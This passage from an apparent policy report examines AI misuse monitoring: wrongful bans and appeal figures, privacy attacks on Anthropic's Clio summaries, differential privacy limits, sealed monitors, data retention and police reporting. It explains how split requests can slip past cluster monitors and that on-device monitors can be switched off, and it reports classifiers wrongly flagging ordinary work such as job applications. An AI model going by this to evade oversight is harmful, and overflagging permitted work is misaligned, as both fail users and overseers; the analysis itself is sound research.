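A ban costs the most, because the user may lose unfinished work and a tool they rely on for their job. Anthropic reduces the damage by letting banned users of its consumer plans log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can take, depending on the violation. (Providers can also report users to the police, where a mistake could be worse still.)

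### A researcher and his television

In October 2026, a security researcher who posts as @log4j announced that OpenAI had closed his account for "cyber abuse". He had been reverse engineering the software on his own Samsung television and had published some of the work two days before the ban. He also lost access to about $500 in credit, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng).

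Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" his access. OpenAI didn't mention reverse engineering in the email, so the link between the ban and the television is a plausible inference. An OpenAI researcher had already said publicly that such blocks were mostly accidental, that the boundary was hard to draw and that Codex had never banned reverse engineering.

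A monitor could mistake a harmless user for an attacker. Someone checking what their own television sends to its manufacturer would ask many of the same questions as someone looking for a way to break into other people's televisions.

Other users were affected too. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, dates the first reports of such bans to 12 October. It adds that users of Anthropic's Claude Code were refused when they asked it to decompile programs, but reported no bans. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026) describes similar trouble for people trying to remove ads from their televisions.

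VPNLab.io also reports that researchers who do this sort of work are moving to open-weight models on their own computers. Providers can't mistakenly flag them there, but also can't detect misusers who make the same move. So false alarms can drive away honest specialists, whose ordinary use would have helped a provider learn what legitimate work looks like.

### What appeals reveal

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how often it reverses a ban. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with later editions of its transparency figures, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts, quotes the appeal figures for the second half of 2025.

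| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. This could mean that a larger share of its bans were mistaken, that it became more willing to correct mistakes, or that different kinds of people appealed. The bans also may not be fully comparable, because the 2025 reports describe action for breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 reports also mention the terms of service and unsupported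 regions.

The 42,000 reversals come to about 0.4% of the bans in that period, but they may not include every mistake. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and others may have given up or opened a new account. If all bans were mistaken at the rate that appealed bans were reversed, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. That is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of fraudulent accounts. The true number could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or higher if Anthropic wrongly rejects many appeals.

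Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from these figures either, because that requires the number of harmless accounts. The figures also don't separate bans for suspected weapons research from bans for signing up in the wrong country. A provider could learn more by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and could publish the results by type of violation.

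An appeal works like another review, so it helps most when the person deciding it has new information or judges differently. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) shows what can happen without either. In March 2026, Meta gave AI more power over both bans and appeals on Facebook and Instagram. That month, Meta flagged for deletion the accounts of a couple whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers there. A week after they appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told them they could not request another.

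More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that older tools caused the bans journalists had asked about. Even if the 13% figure is right, a system that makes fewer mistakes can still be bad at correcting them.

Publicity can help when an appeal has failed. Meta restored one community group's accounts only after the New York Times intervened, and OpenAI reversed the television researcher's ban after it had caused an outcry. Ordinary users can only submit a form and then hear nothing, according to No AI Lockout. Anthropic's appeals page has carried a notice that replies are taking longer than normal.

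### What banks learned from split deposits

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid the report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. As with a split task, each deposit looks ordinary, so the bank has to consider several together to detect the pattern.

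Many honest businesses make deposits that look the same. A restaurant may take in $9,000 in cash every weekend, and a shop may go to the bank early because its insurance covers no more than $10,000 on the premises. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax agency, examined a sample of 278 structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. The tax agency had still seized money from many people whose money was legal, including owners of restaurants and petrol stations.

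Some of the owners may have split their deposits deliberately, so these may not all have been false alarms in the legal sense. But the law against structuring exists mainly to expose crimes such as drug dealing and tax evasion, and the pattern turned out to be poor evidence of those. The tax agency had already announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing money from legal sources in such cases, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, told banks in October 2025 guidance that deposits close to $10,000 require a suspicious activity report only if the bank also has some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the rule.

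An AI provider has a weaker case than a bank for acting on a pattern of split requests alone, since splitting a question into parts isn't a crime and people often do it to get better answers. A provider also usually knows less about its customers than a bank, which has checked their identities and can often see where their money comes from.

AI users are better off in one respect, though. A banned user of Claude at least knows about the ban and can appeal, while a customer whose bank closes an account after reporting suspicious activity may never learn why. The law forbids American financial firms to tell customers about these reports, and the firms filed about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN.

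## Protecting private conversations during monitoring

Monitoring also affects people who are never flagged. Their conversations pass through the same systems, and many contain medical worries, business plans or details about other people. How much privacy they lose depends on what the monitor keeps and who can see its results.

### Four kinds of exposure

Automated scanning, in which software reads and scores a conversation, is the mildest privacy exposure. Storing the conversation leaves a copy that a thief or a court might later obtain. Staff may also read the conversation, and a summary of many conversations may reveal something about one person. OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

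A stateless monitor already scans every request. Stateful monitoring mainly adds storage, because a monitor can't compare today's request with last month's unless the provider kept last month's. A cumulative judge that stays within one conversation is an exception. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the content OpenAI stores is subject to subpoenas and emergency requests. It also quotes OpenAI's long-term plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device, so that even OpenAI could not read them.

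Staff read more of users' conversations when they review a pattern than when they review a single request. A flagged request may require reading only one exchange, but a flagged account may come with months of history, and a flagged cluster may include requests from unrelated users. Providers also summarise conversations because nobody can read millions of them, and those summaries can expose private details.

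Automated scanning is more intrusive when it analyzes many requests together. A question about morning sickness, employment law or flats near a particular hospital reveals little by itself, but together the three may reveal a pregnancy that the user has told nobody about. A monitor built to infer a misuser's plan from scattered questions can infer an honest person's secrets in the same way.

### How Clio summarises conversations

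Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. "Maria from Leeds asks whether her new tablets cause rashes" might become "asks about side effects of medication".
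2. Software computes an embedding of each topic description and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model audits the summaries and removes any cluster that still seems to contain private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

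To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Their definition of private information included even details that would identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. But the audit measured accidental leaks, and an attacker might be able to extract private information that it didn't find.

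### Clio as a safety tool

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit, and it can link the results to individual accounts. It relies instead on restricting access to the results to a small number of authorised staff. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations, but that commitment applies to research.

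In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and banned them. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. Clio also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to escape a simple text search, but Clio grouped their requests by meaning.

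Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers flagged too many conversations about job applications, network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged too few translations of sexually explicit text, and only 31% of the conversations in one cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

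Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the ratings, so some of the disagreements may have been its mistakes rather than the classifiers'. Summaries are still useful here because they let a provider learn that its classifier misjudges job applications without learning who is applying.

### What an outsider could recover

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether someone outside Anthropic could use Clio's published summaries to learn a particular person's medical history. The outsider could add their own conversations to the material Clio analysed. The researchers used a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats for the victims. An outsider who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom identified the disease in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always right when naming one.

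The 65% came from a version of Clio that ran on Qwen models. With Claude models, the figure was about 17%. Guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time, but a guesser, unlike the outsider, can't tell which guesses are right. When the sample had 100,000 conversations and Clio ran on Claude models, the outsider recovered the disease in only 2% of cases, even when they knew five symptoms.

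The main tests left out Clio's final audit, so Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately on 163 clusters that had revealed a disease. The audit flagged none of them and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating. Its stated grounds were that age and gender are common details and that the summaries contained no names. These points were correct, but they didn't account for what the details revealed in combination.

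When the researchers reported this, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and commented on how feasible the attack was. It said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026, it announced a pilot that gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic's staff checked before sharing them and later published.

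Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially as a result. It thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward" because the attacker would not know a study's questions or dates in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling from a vast amount of traffic and then get past human reviewers.

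Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design. They add that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert large numbers of conversations, and that Anthropic's own threat reports describe people doing this routinely.

Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, a victim's conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out, however many others the attacker plants. The audit is weaker evidence because the Imperial team worked from finished clusters and could not plant any conversations. Anthropic also treats the outsider who plants conversations and the malicious researcher as separate threats, but a researcher who planted conversations would already know the questions.

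The dispute matters most for summaries that a provider publishes or shares. Outsiders can't read the results of a safety run, so mainly Anthropic's own staff can see them.

### Minimum sizes and redaction

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured how well two common precautions work. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted "canaries" in many of them, such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers. He then grouped the conversations into clusters and produced summaries that quoted examples. For 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, at least one canary appeared in the summary.

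Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to remove anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32.

The software had patterns written to match the canaries, so its perfect result is less impressive than it sounds. Mehta acknowledges that such patterns would miss a description like "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup". He didn't test the two precautions separately, so the results don't show how much the minimum cluster size contributed. That minimum also counted conversations rather than people, so all 25 conversations in a cluster could come from one user. Clio avoids this by also setting a minimum number of accounts.

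### Differential privacy

Precautions like these may work well in practice, but nobody can prove how much they protect. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It requires that the published results be almost as likely whether or not any one record is in the data. A procedure M meets this standard if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

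Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose a company publishes how many conversations last week were about bankruptcy. The true number is 40 if you had such a conversation and 39 if you didn't. Someone who already knew about the other 39 could tell from the exact number whether you had one, so the company adds a small random number (positive, negative or zero) before publishing. With a standard kind of noise and an ε of 1, it publishes "40" with a probability of 46% if you had the conversation and 17% if you didn't. The first probability is e (about 2.7) times the second, which is the most the formula allows.

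If the snoop had thought there was a 50% chance that you had asked about bankruptcy, seeing "40" would raise their estimate to 73%. With an ε of 0.1, the estimate would rise only to about 52%, but the published number would often be wrong by ten or more. With an ε of 10, the estimate could rise above 99.99%, so the guarantee would give you very little protection.

### What Urania's guarantee costs

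Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system like Clio that guarantees differential privacy. Urania groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a language model then writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations. A rare detail can't appear in the summary unless it was already on the list.

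Each step that uses the conversations takes up part of a privacy budget, and the steps' ε values add up. The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The ε totals include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| Liu and colleagues' label | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
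| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting lets one conversation change the odds of a result by a factor of up to about 150, and it loses more than nine-tenths of the topics. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Much of the loss comes from the clustering method, which places many cluster centres far from any real conversations, so a better method might lose fewer topics.

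Moving from "very low" to "low" privacy removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect the clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. If it leaves out the unusual ones, the system would be especially poor at finding new forms of misuse.

A language model that compared the summaries rated Urania's better than the unprotected system's in 62 to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good, because both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately.

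Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With an ε of 25, the outsider's guesses about diseases were right in 15 to 51% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. With an ε of 50, the range was 58 to 100%. Both settings protect privacy far less than those a company would normally choose, so it is encouraging that an ε of 25 helped this much.

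### Five thousand accounts and one person

Suppose 5,000 accounts belong to a spam campaign, and 20,000 other accounts ask about the same topic in a normal week. A differentially private count would rise from about 20,000 to about 25,000. With an ε of 1, the noise would change the count by more than ten only about once in 40,000 weeks, so the campaign would be easy to see. Clio's minimum cluster sizes wouldn't hide it either.

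A campaign spread evenly over 200 topics would add only 25 accounts to each. Even a clear rise in a topic's count would not show which accounts were extra or whether they were honest. To ban them, the provider would have to look at records that it can link to accounts, but it could limit that search to the suspicious topic.

Suppose one person sends 12 requests that together would help them make a weapon. If the requests are on different topics, each is hidden in a large cluster of harmless ones. If they are all on one rare topic, they form a cluster from a single account, and Clio drops such clusters in its research runs. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

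Differential privacy makes this a mathematical certainty. An alarm is a result like any other, so the formula also limits how much more likely it becomes when the misuser is present. If the guarantee covers everything one person sends, then

chance of catching a lone misuser ≤ e^ε × chance of a false alarm + δ

With an ε of 1, a negligible δ and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor can catch the misuser at most 0.27% of the time. For the monitor to be able to catch the misuser 80% of the time at the same false alarm rate, ε would have to be at least 6.7. Any one person's presence in the data could then make some results 800 times more likely, even if that person had only asked about bankruptcy. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

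Urania's guarantee is weaker because it covers one conversation instead of one person, so frequent chatbot users get less protection. If someone spreads 12 requests over 12 conversations, an ε of 1 for each conversation becomes 12 for the person, and the formula no longer rules out detection. Urania might still not detect the requests, because 12 conversations would barely change its counts.

### Sealed monitors

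A provider that wants to catch the person with 12 requests needs a monitor that can examine one person's history. The provider can still limit who else sees that history, for example by running the monitor in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Outsiders can also verify which program a TEE is running. A judge model inside the TEE could read all 12 requests and release nothing unless it raised an alarm.

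Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system of this kind that Google already uses for statistics. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, also running in a TEE, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. In one example, a small language model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and only differentially private totals leave the hardware. Google publishes the code so that outsiders can check what it does.

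Google's system could not report a lone misuser because its totals are designed to hide individuals. A misuse monitor would have to flag particular people instead. This would protect the privacy of everyone it didn't flag, but when misuse is rare, most of the people it exposed would be innocent.

Users would also have to trust the provider to look only for what it said it would. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* warns that someone could turn safety monitoring into surveillance. It proposes that the monitor and the monitored party both sign a plan listing the permitted questions. An open-source classifier running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would answer only those questions, and both parties would have to sign any change. A provider could make signing the plan a condition of access.

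Confidential computing seems to reduce performance only modestly. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reports a loss of no more than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper processors. The same paper lists successful side-channel attacks, in which attackers infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet prevent these attacks. Gloria Z writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that it is unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable.

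OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews Private Safety Processing, a system for businesses that is meant to look for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. The conversations stay on the customer's computers, and OpenAI is developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives a signal that gives only the type of activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. The customer can then investigate and share details if it wants to appeal.

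This arrangement could catch an employee who makes 12 suspicious requests. It would also give the employer a reason to read that employee's conversations, so the customer would do some of the reading that OpenAI's staff would otherwise do. If the customer declines to share anything, OpenAI has to decide whether to act on a signal it can't check. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the plan with Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, although Anthropic has since announced a similar system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's claims until it published a technical paper, and that the system doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT users.

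Meta went further for consumers in May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat, a way to talk to its AI on WhatsApp that Meta can't read. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call it the most significant structural change to the privacy of consumer chatbots in two years. The service runs in TEEs and keeps no record between requests, according to *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, which supports the design but acknowledges that it makes safety work based on human review harder. Without that record, a stateful monitor also has no history to examine.

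### Keeping less

A provider can also reduce exposure by deleting records sooner. In Google's system, each encryption key has an expiry date, after which the key service erases it and the data becomes unreadable. Cheu and colleagues call this erasure a best effort, since outsiders can't verify it. But a provider that kept records for only one day would miss a task spread over several weeks.

A provider could also keep suspicion scores and delete the text. Scores are enough to show that an account or cluster deserves attention, as in the earlier example of three accounts and one server, but the judge model in that example would have had no text to evaluate. A score can also harm the person it describes, who may have no way to challenge it once the provider has deleted the text.

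Embeddings keep more of the meaning, but *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that they can reveal sensitive parts of the original text. A provider should therefore protect them as carefully as the conversations. A ledger of neutral facts, like the one Yang and colleagues used for long transcripts, might be a better compromise. It could record that an account asked about ticket security features and leave out the rest of the conversation, provided the model that writes it can predict which facts will matter later.

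### When the user holds the key

Luo and colleagues' system, SealCall, lets an outside company check what an AI agent is about to do without seeing it. Software on the user's side turns the proposed action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts them. The company then compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The user's software decrypts the results and blocks the action if it is too similar to an unsafe example.

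In tests on 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall had an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). Each encrypted comparison took about 0.18 seconds in a typical set-up, which is fast enough for many agents. Encryption didn't change any of the 760 decisions the researchers checked. However, the user holds the key and makes the final decision, so a misuser could ignore the result. SealCall therefore suits a business checking its own agents but wouldn't help a provider look for misuse among users it doesn't know.

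A monitor that runs entirely on the user's device has the same weakness, because the user may be able to switch it off. It would also have to use a smaller, less accurate model than a data centre could run. Keeping everything on the device doesn't guarantee privacy either. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) points out that running a model at home removes the need to trust a cloud company but doesn't control what the software on the computer does with prompts, which may remain in memory or files.

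## When monitoring is justified

A monitor that users can switch off won't stop someone who is determined to misuse a model, so a provider has to keep some records outside that person's control. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. People can assemble some grave harms from requests that look harmless one at a time.
2. Only kept and linked records reveal these harms.
3. The harm averted outweighs the burden on ordinary users.
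4. No less intrusive measure does as well.

The argument needs all four, and it may succeed for one kind of misuse and fail for another.

### Harm assembled from many requests

AI companies support the first premise most strongly. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The 2025 espionage campaign is the best real example, and security researchers such as Brown and colleagues have reproduced the pattern in tests.

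The evidence for biology is weaker. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes some of the research for which Anthropic closed accounts in 2026. One project would have made bird flu more harmful to mammals, and another would have repeatedly mutated chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute. Anthropic argued that such requests can look beneficial on their own but show clear warning signs in context. However, it found no concrete case of a scientist with bad intentions, and it accepted that the work might have led to vaccines. The researchers had also aroused suspicion because they hid their locations or appeared to have links to foreign governments or militaries. A plan to mutate a virus already looks dangerous, so these cases don't show that someone could combine harmless-looking requests to make a weapon.

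The risk may be growing, however. Anthropic designed the safeguards on its older models mainly to keep novices from recreating known bioweapons. The Florida radio station WDBO quotes the company as saying it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models, which can help with complex research.

Jameel Jaffer accepted this kind of reasoning in general when he wrote about the mosaic theory while at the American Civil Liberties Union, but it doesn't prove that any particular set of requests is dangerous. Brown and colleagues also found that weak models could answer most of the questions that Claude refused. The first premise is therefore well supported for hacking and plausible for biology, but a provider would have to show separately that it holds for other harms.

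### What providers keep

Anthropic's argument for the second premise is that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts. A provider that discards each interaction right after analysing it cannot compare it with later ones. In a risk report that Channel Insider quotes, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day storage rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but considered it essential.

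The rule applies only to the six models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which are versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Business customers who use older models keep their existing arrangements. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises consumers that it will remove deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API.

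The table leaves out flagged material, which providers may keep for longer.

| Service | What the provider keeps | What it can no longer find |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's consumer plans | Chats until the user deletes them, then for up to 30 days | Parts of a task in chats the user deleted over 30 days ago |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, by default | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days | Parts sent before the stored period |
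| OpenAI's API, by default | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days | Parts sent more than 30 days ago |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers for 55 days | Parts sent more than 55 days ago |
| Zero-retention contracts | No prompts or answers | Patterns across separate conversations |

If the four ticket questions arrived five weeks apart, a 30-day record would hold at most one of them, and a 55-day record at most two. Zero retention is less of an obstacle when someone splits a task within one conversation, because a cumulative judge can work without stored records.

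Anthropic keeps chats that its classifiers flag as violations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, including in its commercial products. Keeping these records helps it recognise people who break the rules openly and come back, but does little to detect a well-split task, because the parts don't get flagged. A score may also be kept for five years after the chat is deleted, when nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

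### Zero retention and its exceptions

API customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out of its logs, and they are responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. Even for approved customers, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so staff can review them.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Under Private Retention, it stores encrypted content that staff can't review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for severe risks, it may store content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Safety Retention is more intrusive for people whose requests get flagged, yet it would probably miss a split task, because requests that look innocent aren't stored.

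Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several steps customers must take to reach zero retention, one of which concerns the prompts Google logs to detect abuse. Customers who buy Claude through another company's cloud may still be subject to Anthropic's rule. Google Cloud, for example, requires customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

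Anthropic has since relaxed the data retention rule it had called essential. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their own staff's use of the models. Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention until its new system was ready. It may have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the models, or it may have accepted that it could miss some misuse in order to keep their business.

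Sun and colleagues point out that records don't help much if nothing connects the accounts that sent the requests. So the second premise is true in a limited form. Finding a task split across conversations requires somebody to keep records of them, but that need not be the provider, and the records may not be enough.

### Putting a price on the burden

Nobody has published the numbers needed to tell whether the harm that monitoring averts outweighs its burden on users. Suppose that monitoring 10 million people lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people by one percentage point. That saves an average of ten lives a year, which at $10 million a life is worth $100 million, or $10 per user. The monitoring is then worthwhile if the average user minds it less than losing $10 a year. If it lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the benefit is ten cents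 per user a year.

The calculation makes the third premise look strong for catastrophes, since even a small reduction in a terrible risk can be worth a lot. But it should count only the attacks that monitoring prevents, not those that misusers carry out by switching to another model. An average also hides how unevenly the burden falls. Most users will never notice the monitor, but the few it wrongly flags may lose their accounts or be visited by police.

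### Threats reported to the police

In three recent cases, critics have accused AI companies of telling the police too much or too little. All three concern threats or other signs of violence in the conversations themselves, and none involved decomposition. They are evidence of how companies handle worrying conversations once they find them, not of whether linking requests works.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account and has confirmed that staff considered telling the police. They decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan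 for serious physical harm. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school, then herself. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI's decision not to tell the police angered the Canadian authorities, although the local police already knew of other worrying behaviour.

OpenAI set a high threshold because, according to Seek Your Sounds, a Canadian radio site, it tries not to over-enforce its policies, since a police visit can be distressing. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had since changed its rules and would have reported the messages under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

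The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. This failure to link the two accounts is the only part of the case that bears on monitoring across accounts.

In August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". According to the San Francisco Standard's reporting, summarized in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the man wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned his account. He told the newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. According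 to Daniel Boguslaw, a journalist at the American Prospect, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing its own policy. The refusal kept the conversation private but left the police with an accusation they couldn't easily assess.

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida arrest report, which says a woman told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages, and its reviewers read them and alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff says she later told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled her messages, according to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

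Tumbler Ridge alone does not show that companies should report more accounts. People know about that account because of what its owner did, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned whose owners never hurt anyone. If there were a thousand, reporting them all would have sent the police to those owners' homes too.

Outsiders also can't tell how companies make these decisions. Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno studied what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish about users who seek help with violence. According to Brinsa, they found that the companies explain clearly what users may not do but say little about who inside the company handles a violation. Brinsa doesn't object to either of Anthropic's reports, but he points out that the company's policies give no threshold for reporting a user.

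### Silence and wider use

Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may stop once they learn that staff could read what they write and call the police. The sheriff's warning that users are "never truly anonymous" has some value if it deters people from making threats, but it can also silence someone who has violent thoughts, doesn't want to act on them and has nobody else to tell.

The best evidence on whether monitoring deters legitimate use comes from Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that readership of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Reading these articles is legal, so many of those who stopped were probably just curious. The effect on chatbot users could be smaller, because monitoring by a company may frighten them less than monitoring by a government,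 or larger, because they reveal more about themselves in a conversation than by looking up a page.

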